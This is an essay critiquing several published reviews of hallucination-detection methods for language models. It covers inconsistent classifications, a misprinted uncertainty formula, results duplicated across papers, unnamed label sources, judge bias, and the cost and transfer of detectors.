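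Guo and colleagues' review avoids some of this overlap by dividing fact-checking into stages. A language model that compares a claim with evidence belongs to the verdict stage, wherever the evidence came from.

SelfCheckGPT is harder to classify from the review by Qi and colleagues because they call it reference-free in one section and "source-grounded" in another, although it compares a model's answers with one another and needs no source document. Their tables also record whether each method tests faithfulness, factuality or both. The following entries are for five methods that rely on some form of consistency. One of them, InterrogateLLM, tries to reconstruct the question from the answer and compares the result with the original.

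| Method | Tests faithfulness | Tests factuality |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Yes | No |
| EigenScore | Yes | No |
| Semantic entropy | No | Yes |
| InterrogateLLM | No | Yes |
| SAC3 | Yes | Yes |

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy both sample several answers and check whether they agree, so it's hard to see why they have opposite entries in this column. A developer who used the column to filter for factuality detectors would keep one method and discard the other.

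Kang and colleagues handle overlap better. They classify each method separately by its basic idea, the number of answers it needs, the access it requires and whether it needs training. A method can also have two basic ideas, as semantic entropy does. But they are less consistent about the boundary between uncertainty methods and judges. Their introduction presents uncertainty methods as an alternative to judges and cites LM vs LM as a judge, but their main table lists it as an uncertainty method.

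Their results table also includes a Google search checker and a method in which several language models work together. Both are useful for comparison, but neither has the advantage that Kang and colleagues claim for uncertainty methods, which don't depend on the internet or a second model.

*TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes the software library that the results come from. The two papers share four authors, but *TruthTorchLM* correctly classifies P(True) as gray-box, while the review lists it as black-box.

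Shorinwa and colleagues divide the subject differently again. They discuss semantic entropy under token-level methods, while Kang and colleagues put it under both token probability and consistency. Shorinwa and colleagues also make mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its output, one of their four main categories. They acknowledge that researchers have not widely applied it to uncertainty, so the category contains ideas for future detectors as well as methods developers could use now.

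Readers also have to check the formulas. Shorinwa and colleagues describe a score that picks out the least likely token in an answer, but they print it as the maximum of log p. For tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.20, that formula picks the token at 0.99, while the correct one, the maximum of −log p, picks the token at 0.20. They print the correct formula when they describe SelfCheckGPT, so the first version is probably a misprint, but a developer who copied it would build a detector that scores every answer by its most likely token.

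### Methods without scores

Qi and colleagues name a metric for each of the 105 methods but give no results. The metrics measure different things. The entry for FActScore is precision, which is the score the method gives to a text. The entry for SelfCheckGPT is the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the method's scores match the labels, so only this second metric measures detector accuracy.

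Some entries also leave out much of the work they describe. The entry for Cheng and colleagues' study of how step-by-step reasoning affects detection lists one model family and one method, but the experiments covered four models and eight detectors.

Qi and colleagues report that 49 of the 105 methods (46.7%) come with their own dataset. This doesn't mean that almost half of the detectors have passed only tests set by their own developers. Many of the 49 are benchmarks, such as TruthfulQA, whose whole purpose is to provide a new dataset, and a paper that introduces a dataset may also test its detector on older ones. Papers without a new dataset can still choose old ones that suit their method.

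The count of 49 is also rough. It includes two methods whose entries in the column for new datasets are "Guidelines" and "Taxonomy". FActScore counts as having no new dataset, although another table in the same review lists it as a dataset with 6,500 samples.

A more useful figure would be the number of detectors tested by people other than their developers, using labels the developers didn't choose. The review does at least help people run such tests by listing 12 datasets for evaluating detectors, nine limited to summaries or dialogue and none newer than 2023. It also describes BUMP, a set of paired texts that differ by one deliberate factual error. If a detector gives both texts in a pair the same score, it has missed the error, and the tester knows which error it was.

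Qi and colleagues ran one small test of their own. They gave four detectors four summaries, one for each combination of faithful or unfaithful and true or false. One detector, WeCheck, is a small trained model. The other three used GPT-3.5: SelfCheckGPT, a prompt from the HaluEval benchmark, and FacTool, which searches the web.

| Summary | WeCheck | SelfCheckGPT | HaluEval prompt | FacTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
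| Faithful and true | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Faithful but false | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Unfaithful but true | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Unfaithful and false | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

The review lists WeCheck as a faithfulness detector, but its verdicts match the factuality of all four summaries and the faithfulness of only two. In the third row, for example, WeCheck accepts a summary that places an injured chameleon in a Cardiff park, although the source names the park without mentioning Cardiff.

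Qi and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to judge one standard can influence its verdicts on the other. Four summaries are far too few to show this, though it may be true. If all four detectors had guessed at random, with a 50% chance of judging each summary correctly, there would be a 23% chance that at least one got the factuality of every summary right. The test is more useful as an example of how much detectors can disagree.

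### A comparison with missing details

Kang and colleagues name the dataset and the answering model for every score, which makes their review more useful for choosing a detector. But their results aren't independent of the software paper that Yaldiz and colleagues had published three months earlier. At least 15 of the 16 rows are identical in both papers to the third decimal, so readers might mistake the repeated figures for confirmation by a second experiment.

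The tests also cover only 13 of the 35 methods in the review's main table. The other three rows of results are for the search checker, the method that uses several language models and a graph-based method that the main table leaves out. HaloScope, Lookback Lens and the semantic entropy probes have no scores, so a developer can't tell from the review whether they work better than the methods it tested.

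The largest gap is that Kang and colleagues don't specify what data they used to train SAPLMA and LARS for these experiments. They consider it unsurprising that these two detectors did best on short answers, since both learn from labelled data. Their description of SAPLMA mentions a set of true and false sentences on several topics. If they trained it on those sentences, its AUROC of 0.85 on trivia is evidence that it works on unfamiliar data. If they trained it on other TriviaQA answers, the score shows only that it works on questions similar to those in its training data.

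The source of the correctness labels is also unclear. Kang and colleagues discuss both word overlap and judges, but they name only the datasets and models when describing their own experiments. Yaldiz and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini as the judge in their sample code for TriviaQA. If the experiments used the same setting, GPT-4o-mini graded its own answers in half of the trivia results. It probably graded them fairly well because it had an answer key, but readers should be able to check.

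For biographies, Yaldiz and colleagues report that the library splits each text into claims and labels them with SAFE, the method based on Google searches. This labeling method may explain part of the drop in scores between short answers and biographies, which Kang and colleagues attribute to texts with many claims being harder.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the claims are false, and that SAFE rejects 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. If SAFE's mistakes are unrelated to a detector's scores, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score about 0.71, close to the best biography score in the comparison, 0.717. Long answers may well be harder for other reasons, but without knowing how accurate SAFE was on these biographies, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the detectors and how much from SAFE's labels.

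### Judges in two roles

Both reviews treat judges as a way to detect hallucinations and to label data for testing other detectors. Qi and colleagues give more attention to labelling. They warn that judges can be biased and sensitive to their prompts, and argue that a labelling model's ability limits what a benchmark can measure. They call human evaluation the "ultimate gold standard", but note that people need clear guidelines to label consistently.

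The review's tables don't reflect these warnings. One column lists the models behind each method, but it covers both the model that does the checking and any model that generated artificial test data, so a reader who sees GPT-4 there can't tell which it did. The review explains why the source of a label matters, but the dataset tables that readers would use to choose a benchmark give the labels, such as "consistent/inconsistent", without recording whether a person or a model assigned them.

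Qi and colleagues also rate judges rather generously as detectors. They call cross-examination "particularly adept" at finding subtle hallucinations but give no comparison to support the claim. In Kang and colleagues' results, cross-examination came 14th of 16 on trivia answers from LLaMA. Its poor rank may be partly due to the measure, because AUROC favours detailed scores and an examiner gives only a verdict of correct or incorrect.

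Kang and colleagues mention judge bias only when they discuss labels. They make a similar point about self-checking, that a model may be biased when it assesses its own answers, but they don't discuss what happens when one model does both jobs. The software makes this easy to do by accident. In the sample code for long answers, GPT-4o-mini writes the answer, splits it into claims and writes the questions for checking them. In the trivia code, it supplies the labels. Users can choose a different model for each step, but many people start from sample code, so a warning there might have more effect than one in a review.

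### Transfer and cost

Both reviews warn that trained detectors may fail on new kinds of text, but neither provides much evidence. Qi and colleagues write that a model trained on news summaries "may fail spectacularly" in another domain. The only source they cite is the 2018 paper that introduced FEVER, which is about Wikipedia claims and doesn't test hallucination detectors on summaries. The warning is sensible, though, and later studies of hidden-state probes support it.

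Kang and colleagues had better evidence available in a study by Bakman and colleagues, which has several of the same authors. They cite it on how to set thresholds and handle long answers, but don't mention its finding that a threshold for P(True) set on school maths worked badly on trivia. P(True) needs no training, so a developer would want to know that this result is an exception to their description of methods without training as generally more robust to new data.

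Kang and colleagues write that untrained methods are often more efficient because nobody has to build a dataset or train a model. That is true of setup, but these methods can be less efficient in use. A trained classifier such as SAPLMA needs only one answer per question, while a method that draws ten extra samples would generate a million extra answers for every 100,000 questions. A company with many users may therefore save money by paying people to label training data, though one with few users may prefer to pay for the samples. The review's table shows which methods need several answers, so readers can make a rough estimate of running costs.

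Qi and colleagues point out that search calls may be too slow for a live chatbot, and that a large judge such as GPT-5 is better suited to checking stored text in batches. They suggest estimating how serious each suspected error is and sending only the most serious to an expert. They give no prices or times, although the VeriScore and MiniCheck papers had reported some before the review's literature search ended. Prices date quickly, but reporting that GPT-4 cost more than 400 times as much as MiniCheck would still show readers that the choice of judge matters.

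### Is a map enough?

A review can be useful even if it describes methods without ranking them. Shorinwa and colleagues argue that practitioners have difficulty finding useful uncertainty methods because there are so many, and that a clear classification can help. For example, a developer who can't see a model's token probabilities can immediately rule out every method that needs them.

A ranking of the 105 methods reviewed by Qi and colleagues could also mislead readers, because the methods use different datasets, models and metrics, and their published scores can't be meaningfully compared. Many of the methods also run on models that have since been replaced, so a ranking would probably go out of date sooner than the classification. Qi and colleagues add that the right choice depends on the application. A legal summary that adds a correct legal principle is unfaithful to its source but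 may be more helpful to the reader, so one law firm might want a detector that flags such additions and another might not.

These are good reasons not to rank the methods, but a review should still report the conditions of each test, such as who supplied the labels. The table below lists what a reader needs to judge one score, and what Kang and colleagues provide for SAPLMA on trivia.

| What a reader needs | What the review provides |
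|---|---|
| Test questions | 1,000 from TriviaQA |
| Model that wrote the answers | LLaMA-3 8B |
| Accuracy of the ranking | AUROC 0.850, PRR 0.726 |
| Data used to train the detector | Unclear for these experiments |
| Source of the correctness labels | Not named |
| Share of answers that were wrong | Not given |
| Recall and false-alarm rate at a stated threshold | Not given |
| Computation per answer | One answer needed, no time or price |

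For an agreement method, the review should also give the number of samples and the temperature.

Reviewers often can't fill in every row, because the original papers may not contain the information. Writing "not reported" would still help readers see which results to treat with caution and help researchers see which tests to repeat. Adding the source of the labels and the training data for all 105 methods would take about 53 hours at half an hour per method, which seems manageable for a team that has already read the papers.
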